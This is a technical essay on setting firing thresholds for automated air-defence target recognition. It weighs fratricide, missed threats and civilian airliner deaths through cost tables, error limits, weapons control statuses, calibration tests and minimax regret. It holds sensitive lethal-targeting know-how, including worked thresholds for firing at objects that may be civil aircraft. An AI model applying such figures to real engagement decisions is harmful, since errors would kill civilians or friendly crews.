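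In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* on practical concerns, a military lawyer objects that lawyers must now advise commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but cannot tell them how much certainty overcomes that presumption. An abstention rule needs a number for this threshold. The law provides the presumption and requires a check, but it doesn't set the number, and experts' views on related questions differ so widely that de Wijze and colleagues doubt they can offer practical guidance.

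The presumption of civilian status belongs in the decision rule, which can require holding fire unless there is positive evidence of hostility. Building it into the classifier's prior, by setting the prior probability of civilians higher than their actual share, would make its probabilities wrong for every other purpose.

The duty to verify can also require a ship to defer when the cost table would not. With M at 500 and three opportunities left, a ship may fire at once under the earlier table when the probability of hostility is above 0.86. If the ship can safely use one opportunity to check, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the check is feasible and therefore required. That argument fails at the last opportunity because no time is left to check.

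### Why proportionality doesn't cover mistakes

The civilian figure in a cost table is not a judgment of proportionality. The protocol prohibits attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Pavlischek (2010) writes in *Proportionality in Warfare* that the proportionality principle deals almost entirely with harm to non-combatants that the attacker foresees but doesn't intend.

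An airliner that a unit mistakes for a bomber is itself the target, so its passengers' deaths are not incidental, and there is no military advantage to weigh them against. If the table assigns a cost of 200 to engaging a civil aircraft and 20 to missing a hostile one, those figures only determine how strong the evidence must be before the unit fires. They don't permit the unit to trade one civil aircraft for ten hostile ones. A unit that ignored a clear civilian signal couldn't defend itself by showing that its losses over the year were below the expected cost.

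Proportionality applies when the target is hostile and shooting it down would endanger others, for example because an interceptor might pass close to an airliner. A commander then has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, even if engaging has the lowest cost in the hostile column.

### Can a mistaken killing have a price?

Some people object to assigning any figure to civilian misidentification. They hold that killing an innocent person by mistake wrongs that person, and that no benefit to others makes up for it. The passengers in an airliner have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, whatever a radar operator believes about them.

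The cost table gives this objection some support. Suppose a ship has one last opportunity to fire at an object that is either a missile or the small civil aircraft with four people on board. Shooting down the aircraft has a cost of 200. A missile that gets through would kill ten sailors on average, so M is 500 at 50 per sailor, and an interceptor succeeds four times in five. The ship should then fire if the probability of a missile is above one third. If the missile would kill 100 sailors, M is 5,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.05. Under these costs, the ship should fire even at an object that is almost certainly a civil aircraft, because so many sailors would die if it were a missile.

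The usual reply is that anyone willing to fire accepts some risk of mistakenly killing a civilian. Treating that mistake as infinitely bad would forbid every shot with any chance of hitting a civilian, and no sensor rules that out completely. A state that took this position would have to give up air defence wherever civilians fly, and its people would die in attacks it could have stopped. Hardly anyone who objects to putting a number on the mistake wants a state to give up its defences in this way.

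The reply shows that the acceptable risk to innocent people can't be zero, but not that this risk may grow without limit as the number of sailors on the ship grows. Someone can consistently accept a 2 per cent chance of killing civilians to protect ten people but refuse a 95 per cent chance to protect a hundred.

The legal scholar Adil Haque holds that a soldier must reasonably believe a target is lawful before killing, so a large possible benefit can't replace that belief. A designer could turn this into a fixed minimum probability that a target is hostile. With a minimum of 0.9, the ship would hold fire on anything less likely to be hostile, whatever M was, and would compare expected costs as before for everything else. In the standard example with an operator, the minimum would change nothing, because the unit already needs 0.98 to fire.

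No fixed cost for civilian deaths has the same effect as the minimum. A threshold of 0.9 at the last opportunity would require assigning the civil aircraft a cost of 3,600 when M is 500 and 36,000 when M is 5,000. The minimum, in effect, raises this cost whenever there is more to gain from firing, as the objector wanted.

Requiring a minimum probability of 0.9 before firing can also lead to many more deaths. Suppose 100 objects each have a 0.85 probability of being a missile that would kill ten sailors, and the crews have reached their last opportunity to fire. Firing at all of them would destroy 15 civil aircraft and kill 60 people, and the 17 missiles that got through would kill 170 sailors. Holding fire, as the minimum requires, would leave 850 sailors dead, which is 620 more deaths than firing would cause. Those who support the minimum have to tell the crews that this is the right result,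 even though each object was far more likely to be a missile than not.

A lower minimum would avoid that result. At 0.5, the ship could fire on all 100 objects but not on an object that was probably civilian. But 0.5 looks too low for a law that presumes civilian status in case of doubt. The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued against fixed standards for killing, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", and for building strict moral constraints into decision theory. In a cost table, his approach would mean assigning a much higher cost to misidentifying a civilian instead of setting a cut-off.

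A minimum between 0.5 and 0.9 seems defensible for objects that might be civilian, because it rules out the worst results of a very high M and still lets a crew defend itself against a probable attack. Choosing the exact number is another value judgment, so Rudner's argument applies to it too.

### Which inputs are facts

Much of what goes into a cost table is factual, even where the facts are hard to obtain. The ship's cost of 500 is the product of ten expected deaths and a weight of 50 per death. Evidence about the missile's warhead can correct the estimate of deaths but not the weight.

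| Input | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| Payload of an incoming missile | Fact |
| Number of people on board an aircraft or ship | Fact |
| Probability that an interceptor succeeds | Fact |
| Operator's error rates | Fact |
| Weight of a civilian's life against a soldier's | Value |
| Risk that a crew should accept to check a target | Value |
| Minimum probability before firing at a possible civilian | Value |
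| Cost of escalation after a mistaken attack | Both |

The last row requires a forecast of how another government would react and a judgment of how bad that reaction would be. Intelligence staff can supply the forecast, but they have no special authority over the judgment.

Analysts can also build caution into the factual inputs. Suppose the evidence suggests that a missile would kill from 2 to 18 sailors, with an average of 10, and an analyst reports 18 to be safe. At 50 per death, M rises from 500 to 900, and the ship's threshold for the small civil aircraft at the last opportunity falls from 0.33 to 0.22. The analyst has in effect decided to put more civilians at risk to protect the crew. If the commander has already given the sailors extra weight for the same reason, the table includes that caution twice.

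## Setting error limits instead of stating costs

Officers may agree that a system must not engage more than one friendly aircraft in 100, even if they can't agree how many missed threats are as bad as one fratricide. Designers can work from such limits. The usual approach is to cap the rates of wrongful engagement and abstention, then look for the settings that correctly identify as many hostile objects as possible within those caps. Ralston's variant with a 1 per cent limit on errors was a simple case of this approach.

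Trevor Laine turned the idea into a full design method in his doctoral research at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (2005). His method chooses the sensors, the rule for combining them and the thresholds together, without a figure for the cost of any error. Laine and his supervisor, Kenneth Bauer, later published a paper on the method, *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008). They accept that labelling errors in combat may be very costly, but consider the costs "difficult to quantify".

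### What the designer limits

*A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (Turnbaugh, 2009) describes the window that Laine's method uses for abstention. The classifier gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the system makes a non-declaration whenever the score falls inside the window. The illustrative costs of 100, 20 and 2 produce a window from 0.10 to 0.98, centred at 0.54 and extending 0.44 to either side. Laine treats the centre and width as unknowns, rules out every combination that breaks a limit, and picks the best of those that remain.

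Turnbaugh sets out a list of limits based on the work of Laine and two later researchers:

- Upper limits on critical errors, such as calling a friend hostile, and on less serious ones, such as confusing two types of enemy vehicle.
- Lower limits on the share of targets that the system identifies correctly and the share of objects that it declares at all.
- A lower limit on how many objects from outside the training data it recognises as unknown.
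- A minimum and a maximum number of looks at each target.

The third item deals with novelty, which Chow's rule can miss. All the limits are symbols, which decision makers have to replace with numbers.

Laine also checks both the share of hostile objects that the system labels hostile and the share of "hostile" labels that are right. Engineers usually measure the first, but a crew that sees "hostile" on a screen needs to know the second. Ralston's variant had no limit on the share of "hostile" labels that were wrong. A 5 per cent limit would have prevented the large share of friendly aircraft among those labelled hostile when hostile aircraft were rare.

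A limit on the share of wrong labels can allow bad decisions because it applies to an average. Suppose a system labels 100 aircraft hostile, 90 with a 0.99 probability of being hostile and 10 with a probability of only 0.60. On average 4.9 of the labels will be wrong, so the system meets a 5 per cent limit even though ten of the aircraft it labelled hostile each had a 40 per cent chance of being friendly.

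### Time in the objective

Laine maximises a true positive rate (the share of real targets that the system declares correctly) that also accounts for the time the system needs. Further looks at a target can improve accuracy but delay the decision.

Suppose the measure is correct identifications per minute. A system that takes 10 seconds per target and gets 80 per cent right scores 4.8, and one that takes 15 seconds and gets 90 per cent right scores 3.6. The faster system scores higher even though its error rate is twice as high. Any formula that combines accuracy and time determines how much accuracy can be given up for speed, so the designer has assigned a cost to delay without writing it in a cost table.

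A constant cost may suit an aircraft searching for vehicles on the ground, but it doesn't suit a ship under missile attack. In the earlier example, losing the last engagement opportunity cost 25 times as much as losing the first of three.

### The radar experiment

Laine tested the method on simulated data, where he could control how much the sensors duplicated each other's information, and then on recorded radar data. Laine and Bauer's sample application used two channels of polarised radar and 10 different ground targets. The channels record how a target reflects radio waves vibrating in different directions.

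The experiments compared two ways of combining sensors. A Boolean rule uses simple logic, for example declaring a target only if both channels indicate one. A neural network learns from examples how to combine the outputs. In the dissertation, Laine optimised both at four levels of correlation between sensors. He compared them on the highest true positive rate each could reach and the percentage of threshold settings that met all the limits. The second measure shows how robust a system is, because a system that meets its limits at only a few settings may break them after a small change in conditions.

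Performance appeared to improve when the radar sensors were less correlated, which fits the earlier warning about a network report that only repeats a visual sighting. Laine and Bauer found that each of the two ways of combining the channels was better under some conditions.

The system's performance changed with the number of looks Laine forced it to take, the prior probabilities, the maximum rate of rejection and the acceptable error rates. All of these except the prior probabilities are choices, and a designer who avoids stating costs still has to justify them.

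### Limiting how often the system abstains

Some limits have a factual basis. In Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model, the system may leave at most a fixed share of cases undecided, and the designer finds the thresholds with the lowest error cost per decided case. The designer can base that maximum share on how quickly people can handle the undecided cases. It would be one third for the earlier operator, who could review 20 of the 60 aircraft that appeared in an hour.

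This removes the need to state a cost of deferring, but the model still uses the costs of the two errors, or at least their ratio. Pietraszek's bounded-improvement model instead caps the average error cost and makes abstention as rare as possible. Neither model has a general formula for the thresholds, so a computer has to search for them.

The abstention cap implies a cost of deferring, as the earlier review budget did. For example, if the band that produces exactly 20 reviews an hour runs from 0.15 to 0.97, the illustrative error costs imply a deferral cost of 3.

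### Limiting the worse error

The Neyman–Pearson approach limits the rate of the more serious error and makes the other as rare as possible. Li, Tong and Li (2020) compare it with cost-based methods in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*. They regard some costs as ethically impossible to specify, such as the cost of telling a cancer patient that she is healthy. But they explain that, if the true error rates were known, each limit would correspond to a particular pair of costs, and both methods would produce the same classifier. A hospital that limits missed cancers to 1 per cent has therefore weighed them against false alarms, even if no one has calculated the ratio.

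With real data, the two methods can differ. A common shortcut is to try several cost ratios and keep the one whose error rate on test data is just below the limit. Li and colleagues simulated this with a limit of 10 per cent, four classification methods and three kinds of data. The chosen classifiers met the limit on the test data, but their true error rates could still exceed it, because a cost ratio that only just meets the limit may have done so by luck. Neyman–Pearson methods set some data aside to build in a safety margin, which leaves less data for training.

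The margin can be large. If a system engages 10 of 1,000 friendly aircraft in a trial, its measured rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could easily be higher. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, it can engage no more than four of the 1,000.

### The cost ratio behind a limit

Suppose 9,000 friendly and 1,000 hostile aircraft pass through a sector, no operator is available, and the classifier has three possible settings:

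| Setting | Friends engaged | Hostiles engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 600 |
| Middle | 90 | 700 |
| Lenient | 180 | 780 |

A limit of 1 per cent allows the system to engage 90 friends, so the designer picks the middle setting. Compared with the strict setting, it engages 45 more friends and 100 more hostiles. The middle setting is better only if a fratricide is less than 2.2 times as bad as a missed threat. With the illustrative costs, a fratricide is five times as bad, so the strict setting is better. A commander who agreed with those costs but approved the limit because 1 per cent sounded cautious would accept twice as many fratricides as those costs justify.

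One per cent can also be a large number of aircraft. If a system had assessed each of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign once, this limit would have allowed it to engage 410 of them.

A window of scores can be converted to a cost ratio in the same way if the scores are calibrated probabilities and deferring has the same cost for friends and hostiles. The ratio of the cost of fratricide to the cost of a missed threat is then the lower edge divided by 1 minus the upper edge. For a window from 0.10 to 0.98, this is 0.10/0.02, or 5. Any window centred on 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, however wide it is, so a designer who chooses one because it looks neutral is treating shooting down a friend as no worse than missing a hostile.

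#### When the mix of aircraft changes

Dividing a likelihood-ratio threshold by the prior odds of a friend gives the ratio between the extra loss from engaging a friend and the extra loss from deferring on a hostile. In Ralston's main case this was 81/9, or 9. If the threshold stays at 81 while the mix changes, the ratio changes too:

| Share of friends | Implied ratio | Probability of being hostile at the threshold |
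|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 97% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the rule implies that engaging a friend is less bad than deferring on a hostile, and it would permit fire on an aircraft that was more likely to be friendly than hostile. This happened because the number of hostile aircraft fell while the threshold stayed the same, not because anyone chose to value friends less.

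A limit on the share of friends engaged causes this problem because that share depends only on the sensors and the threshold. When friends rise from 90 to 99 per cent of aircraft, Ralston's threshold of 81 catches 13 hostiles in every 10,000 aircraft instead of 128, but still mislabels about six friends. The error rate for friends stays at 0.06 per cent, so a monthly check against the limit would not reveal the problem.

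### Weapons control statuses

Air-defence units already work under firing rules that state neither costs nor numerical limits. In American doctrine, a commander sets one of three weapons control statuses:

- Weapons free: units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets that they have positively identified as hostile.
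- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

These statuses permit a unit to fire but do not require it to, and the legal duty to verify targets applies under all of them. We can find the cost ratio each status implies by assuming that a unit fires whenever its status allows and has nobody to consult.

The silent aircraft from the first example had a 0.64 probability of being hostile, and the unit had not positively identified it as friendly or hostile. Under weapons free, the unit fires, which makes sense only if a fratricide is less than 1.8 times as bad as a missed threat, while holding fire under weapons tight makes sense only if it is more than 1.8 times as bad. In the quieter sector, where the same silence meant a probability of about 0.25, firing under weapons free would make sense only if a fratricide were less than a third as bad as a missed threat.

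Few commanders would defend that last figure, but a commander who orders weapons free may expect very few friendly aircraft in the area. With a ratio of 5, firing at a silent aircraft is justified once more than about 24 per cent of unidentified aircraft are hostile. A commander could therefore move from weapons tight to weapons free because friendly aircraft have left, without valuing their crews any less. The weapons status reflects both a judgment about costs and an estimate of the mix of aircraft, so an analyst can't infer one from it without knowing the other.

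Under weapons tight, the implied cost ratio depends heavily on how a crew interprets "positively". If one crew accepts a probability of 0.95 as positive identification and another requires 0.98, their implied ratios are 19 and 49, even though both are under the same order.

Weapons hold mainly reflects a judgment about the cost of deferring. Suppose a unit is 99 per cent sure that an aircraft is hostile, but the aircraft isn't attacking. If fratricide costs 100, engaging has an expected cost of 1, so waiting for an order makes sense only if deferring costs less than 1. The self-defence exception fits the earlier results on delay, since an attack on the unit raises the cost of a missed threat and leaves little time to ask for an order.

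The main weakness of weapons free is the risk to civilians. The Defense Science Board (1996) warned in an earlier report that an aircraft that gives no friendly reply is not necessarily hostile. When the example included airliners, the probability that a silent aircraft was hostile was 0.36, compared with 0.18 for a friend and 0.45 for an airliner. If engaging an airliner is twice as bad as engaging a friend, firing makes sense only if a fratricide is less than a third as bad as a missed threat.

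The Board describes rules of engagement as a scale from never firing to firing at every target. The three statuses are coarse steps on that scale. An automated system can use finer steps, and the Board notes that the rules might include thresholds for statistical evidence of identity.

### Choosing between limits and costs

Error limits are easier to agree on than costs. One officer may think a fratricide is as bad as 5 missed threats and another may say 50, yet both could accept a limit of engaging one friend in 1,000. Limits are also easier to test, because testers can count the friends a system engaged in a trial but can't determine from the trial whether 100 was the right cost for each. In an inquiry or a court, a commander can explain that the system had to meet a published limit and did. A table that assigns a cost to killing an airliner's passengers is harder to defend in public, and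 some of the moral objections to such costs are also arguments for fixed limits.

The weaknesses of error limits appear when the evidence changes. With Ralston's three extra sources, a system could mislabel far fewer friends and still catch as many hostiles. Under a 1 per cent limit, the optimiser would instead use the better evidence to catch more hostiles, and would still mislabel up to 1 per cent of friends. If each error had a stated cost, the optimiser would use the evidence to reduce both. A limit gives the system no reason to keep fratricides below the permitted rate, and forbids it from exceeding that rate however many threats it would miss as a result.

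Limits can also be impossible to meet together. With Ralston's four sensors, if 90 per cent of aircraft are friends and both errors are limited to 1 per cent, about 38 per cent of aircraft remain unidentified. If the operators can handle only 20 per cent, at least one limit has to be relaxed. Choosing which one means deciding whether more fratricides, more missed threats or more work for the operators would be worst, which is the comparison the limits were supposed to avoid.

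Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology took different approaches. Mindrup (2005) completed the thesis *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion* under Bauer in the same month as Laine's dissertation, and used an explicit cost function for both errors and non-declarations. Leap (2008), also working under Bauer, took a middle course in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*. His method produces classifiers with different non-declaration rates, then chooses the one that scores best when a decision maker weighs confidence in the system against how often it abstains.

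In air defence, thresholds are better based on costs than on error limits, because the mix of aircraft and the time available can change within minutes. Limits are still a useful check on the result, particularly for civilians, where a mistake in the cost table could do the most harm. If commanders will agree only to limits, the designer should calculate the cost ratio that each limit implies for every mix of aircraft the unit expects, and the commander who approves the limit should sign those ratios too. If the commander refuses to sign one of the ratios, such as 0.82 for the quiet sector, that is a reason to set a separate limit for that sector.

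## Testing a cost table before use

A cost table can lead to bad decisions even if it is coherent and every officer approves it. Before relying on the table, a unit can check for this by varying the costs, testing the probabilities, counting the trials and replaying engagements. These checks work best in that order because varying the costs shows where the thresholds might lie, and the unit can then focus the later checks on aircraft near those thresholds.

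### Varying each cost ratio

Officers who supply cost ratios usually leave a range for each. Suppose that their ranges allow each illustrative cost to be half or twice its stated value. Changing one cost at a time gives these thresholds:

| Change | Hold below | Engage above | Engage above with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Fratricide costs 50 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
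| Fratricide costs 200 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Missed threat costs 10 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Missed threat costs 40 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Deferral costs 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Deferral costs 4 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

If the table sets the cost of fratricide at 50, the unit fires at an aircraft with a 0.97 probability of being hostile. If the correct cost is 100, firing has an expected cost of 3, compared with 2 for deferring. Setting the fratricide cost at half its correct value can raise the expected cost of a decision by as much as 2, and setting it at double can raise it by as much as 1.

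The designer should then count how many decisions each dispute could change. Suppose that, of 1,000 recorded aircraft, 4 have probabilities between 0.96 and 0.99 and 120 have probabilities between 0.05 and 0.20. The dispute about fratricide affects at most 4 decisions and the dispute about missed threats up to 120, so the officers should spend their remaining time on missed threats.

Several costs can also be wrong at once. If fratricide costs 50 and deferral 4, the engagement threshold falls to 0.92. Over all combinations in these ranges, the engagement threshold ranges from 0.92 to 0.995 and the holding threshold from 0.025 to 0.40. The assumed mix of aircraft needs to be varied too. *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007) presents a spreadsheet for comparing recognition algorithms that lets the user change both the prior probabilities and the algorithms' settings.

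### Testing the probabilities near the thresholds

A classifier can have a good overall calibration score even if its probabilities are wrong near the thresholds. Suppose a classifier gives 20 of 1,000 aircraft probabilities averaging 0.99, but only 18 of the 20 are hostile. Its other 980 probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The average gap between stated and actual frequencies, a common measure of calibration, is then less than 0.2 percentage points. But the unit would engage two friendly aircraft, at a cost of 200, when deferring all 20 cases would have cost 40. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) makes the similar point that small shifts near a threshold can reverse individual decisions without worsening the overall calibration error.

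Probabilities near 0 or 1 need particular care when they come from a neural network. According to *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025), once training stops improving a network's results, the network often becomes more confident about cases it already gets right, which pushes its outputs towards 0 or 1. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that three current AI models built to choose between options were all overconfident, with calibration errors of 8.9, 13.8 and 19.3 percentage points. These figures come from the developers of a competing model and don't involve sensor data, but even an error a quarter the size of the smallest would be enough to confuse 0.96 with 0.98.

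A classifier can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. *CalArena* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.6 when the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 when it is 0.99. With the illustrative costs, a unit using this model would defer on the aircraft scored 0.9, at a cost of 2, although engaging would have an expected cost of 1.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the posteriors are wrong, because a single threshold cannot correct errors in opposite directions. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, but "hostile" answers with a posterior of 0.9 are right only 80 per cent of the time, while "not hostile" answers with a posterior of 0.85 are right 90 per cent of the time. The system then accepts unreliable "hostile" answers and rejects reliable "not hostile" ones. Moving the threshold reduces one problem and worsens the other. Separate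 thresholds, perhaps 0.95 for "hostile" and 0.85 for "not hostile", can correct both.

Fumera and colleagues tested this remedy on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of English farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five classes such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds for each class gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at reject rates of up to 20 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy, and five thresholds can fit the peculiarities of one data set better than a single threshold can. Users of the method should choose the thresholds on one set of cases and test them on another. For air defence, the thresholds should also minimise expected cost, whereas the original method counts all errors equally.

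When costs change during an engagement, correcting the probabilities is more practical than correcting the thresholds, because the thresholds would need refitting every time a cost changed. If aircraft that the classifier scores at 0.995 are hostile 98 per cent of the time, the system can convert 0.995 to 0.98 before it applies the cost table.

Testers should also examine each identity separately, because overall results can hide poor performance on a rare one, such as hostile aircraft in a sector where most unidentified aircraft are friendly. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* warns that a system can meet this target while covering 96 per cent of common cases and under 1 per cent of rare ones. Calculating the cut-offs separately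 for each class raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 non-military data sets.

### How many trials a threshold needs

If a system's true error rate is e, its chance of making no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this chance drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials. About 300 error-free trials therefore support an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 support one below 0.1 per cent. At this confidence level, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free trials.

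The same calculation shows how much testing each engagement threshold needs. The table uses a deferral cost of 2 and the earlier illustrative costs for civil aircraft.

| Aircraft engaged by mistake | Cost | Engage above | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly fighter | 100 | 0.98 | 149 |
| Small civil aircraft | 200 | 0.99 | 299 |
| Airliner with 290 people on board | 14,500 | 0.99986 | About 21,700 |

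A trial is an aircraft of known identity that the classifier has scored just above the threshold. Such aircraft may be rare. Ralston's system labelled about 134 in 10,000 unidentified aircraft "hostile". If scores just above 0.98 were equally rare, collecting 149 of them would take more than 11,000 unidentified aircraft. The trials must also be independent. Flying the same jet past the same radar 300 times in clear weather gives much weaker evidence than 300 flights by different aircraft in different conditions.

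If one error occurs, the number of trials needed for the 1 per cent limit rises from 299 to 473. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error, so testers should plan for more than 299.

No realistic trial could support the airliner threshold, but the designer can cap the system's probabilities at the level that testing supports. With 300 error-free trials, the cap would be 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 might be a friendly fighter, engaging the aircraft would have an expected cost of 1, so the unit could still fire. If it might be an airliner, the expected cost would be 145 and the unit would defer. To fire in airspace with scheduled flights, the unit would need separate evidence that the aircraft isn't an airliner, such as a check against flight plans.

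### Replaying engagements

The officers who set the costs have already seen a few sample decisions. For a fuller test, a facilitator can run the rule on recorded or simulated engagements, mostly ones near the thresholds. Officers see the radar picture and the probabilities and say what they would do. They then see the rule's decision and say whether they accept it. Some of these officers should have had no part in setting the costs.

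If an officer revises a cost in response to an objection, the facilitator should rerun every case with the new figure, because a change that corrects one decision also affects others. For example, an officer who wants the unit to fire at 0.975 has to lower the cost of fratricide below 80, and the unit will then also fire at every aircraft above 0.975.

Recordings show only what happened after the crew's actual decision. If the crew fired, nobody knows how the aircraft would have behaved if the crew had deferred, so a simulator has to supply that behavior.

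A replay can also show whether deferral is worth its cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* calculates a break-even review cost by dividing the reduction in error costs by the share of cases deferred. Suppose that on 1,000 recorded aircraft the system's errors cost 600 when it decides every case and 100 when it defers 200 of them. Deferral lowers the total cost if each review costs less than 500/200, or 2.5. At the illustrative cost of 2, deferral is only just worthwhile, so a slightly slower or less accurate operator would remove the benefit.

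### Cost curves

A cost curve shows how well a classifier performs across every combination of costs and aircraft mix. Drummond and Holte (2006) recommend it over the ROC curve for most purposes in *Cost Curves*, partly because it can show whether the difference between two classifiers is statistically significant.

Let h be the share of aircraft that are hostile. The horizontal axis combines this share with the two error costs:

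x = hM / (hM + (1 − h)F)

The vertical axis is the expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the cost of getting every aircraft wrong. For a classifier with a fixed threshold, this cost equals (share of hostiles missed) × x + (share of non-hostiles engaged) × (1 − x). Its graph is a straight line from the share of non-hostiles engaged, at x = 0, to the share of hostiles missed, at x = 1. A rule of never engaging has a line from 0 to 1. At any x, the best setting is the one with the lowest line.

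In the earlier example of 9,000 friendly and 1,000 hostile aircraft, the strict setting engaged 45 friends and 600 hostiles, the middle setting 90 and 700, and the lenient setting 180 and 780. With F at 100 and M at 20, x is 0.022, and the expected cost is 0.014 for the strict setting, 0.016 for the middle one and 0.024 for the lenient one. Never engaging costs 0.022, so a unit with the lenient setting would do better to switch its system off.

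The points where the lines cross show how precise the cost ratio has to be. With this mix of aircraft:

| Misses as bad as one fratricide | Best choice |
|---|---|
| More than 13.3 | Never engage |
| 2.2 to 13.3 | Strict |
| 0.89 to 2.2 | Middle |
| 0.03 to 0.89 | Lenient |

Officers whose answers range from 3 to 13 don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would all choose the strict setting. Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, give a similar example from landslide research, where one model was best for x below 0.8 and another for x above it. A planner only had to know whether a location's x was above or below 0.8. They also describe a study of software that predicts faulty code, in which cost curves showed that the algorithms often did barely better than treating every module alike.

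These curves cover only two actions. The University of Alberta's *Papers Describing Cost Curves* lists Caroline Friedel's 2006 extension to abstaining classifiers. A simpler approach is to add the cost of deferrals to each line and draw a separate graph for each deferral cost the officers consider plausible.

### When officers still disagree

If the officers' answers fall on both sides of a crossing point, someone has to choose between them. One method is minimax regret, which means choosing the decision whose largest regret across the officers is smallest. A decision's regret under one officer's costs is its expected cost minus that of the best available decision.

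Suppose that one officer assigns fratricide a cost of 100 and another assigns it 50, and an aircraft has a 0.97 probability of being hostile. With the first officer's cost, engaging has a regret of 1. With the second officer's cost, deferring has a regret of 0.5. Under minimax regret, the unit should therefore defer. The engagement threshold under this rule is about 0.973, between the officers' own thresholds of 0.98 and 0.96.

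When people disagree about a ratio, the method's answer can depend on the unit of cost. For example, one officer might say a fratricide is as bad as 5 misses and another might say 50. The table shows the largest regret for the same 10,000 aircraft, first with each miss counted as 1 and then with each fratricide counted as 1.

| Choice | Largest regret, in misses | Largest regret, in fratricides |
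|---|---|---|
| Never engage | 375 | 75 |
| Strict | 1,650 | 33 |
| Middle | 3,800 | 76 |
| Lenient | 8,220 | 164 |

Never engaging is the best choice when costs are counted in misses, but the strict setting is best when they are counted in fratricides. The officers should use the outcome whose harm they agree on as the unit. For example, if they agree on how bad a missed missile is but disagree about fratricide, they should count in misses.

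Averaging the regret over the officers' range is less cautious. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives scores that average regret over a limited range of cost ratios, so ratios that nobody considers plausible don't affect the result. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses no costs and instead limits the share of each class that the system may leave undecided.

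Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, looked for settings that would work well across different costs and battlefield conditions. In Kim's simulation, each cell of a grid held an enemy, a friend or clutter, which included civilians. A detector searched for objects, and a classifier labelled each one as enemy or friend, with no non-declaration option. Kim tested 10,000 combinations of detector and classifier thresholds under 16 conditions, which varied the grid size, the numbers of enemies and friends, and the weight on fratricide, either 1 or 5. Kim treated this weight as noise, meaning a factor that the designer cannot control and that a good setting must perform well despite.

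One method chose the setting with the lowest average cost, and another used regression to find a setting whose cost was both low and stable. Kim then tried the chosen settings in two larger battles, with fratricide weights of 10 and 40. With the poorer of two sets of sensors, the regression setting cost slightly less at a weight of 10 (112 compared with 115) but far more at 40 (2,544 compared with 1,433). With the better sensors, it cost less in both battles. Kim preferred the regression method for its performance outside the original range, but these mixed results only weakly support that preference. Sensor quality mattered more, because the better set cut the lowest cost by more than half in every condition Kim used for this comparison.

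The code printed in the thesis also appears to apply the fratricide weight to enemies labelled as friends, instead of friends labelled as enemies. If Kim used that code for the published results, those results show the effect of varying the cost of a missed threat. A designer can catch such a swap by entering one engaged friend and checking that the software records a loss of 100.

### Faults and their signs

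| Sign | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system defers almost everything | The deferral cost leaves out operator errors or lost chances to fire | Compare the number of deferrals with the number of reviews that operators can finish in time |
| The system never defers | Deferring costs more than FM/(F + M) | Recalculate the deferral cost, then compare it with this limit |
| The system never engages | The threshold is higher than the sensors' evidence can reach, as in Ralston's case with 99 per cent friends | Compare the threshold with the highest possible likelihood ratio, then ask whether commanders accept the result |
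| Raising the cost of fratricide doesn't raise the engagement threshold | The software has swapped two cells | Enter one known error of each kind |
| The cost of fratricide falls when friends become rarer | An analyst has counted their rarity twice | Restore the cost and correct the prior |
| A commander changes a cost just after an incident | The change may be a reaction to one outcome | Ask what the incident revealed about the losses, and whether the commander would make the same change after a near miss |
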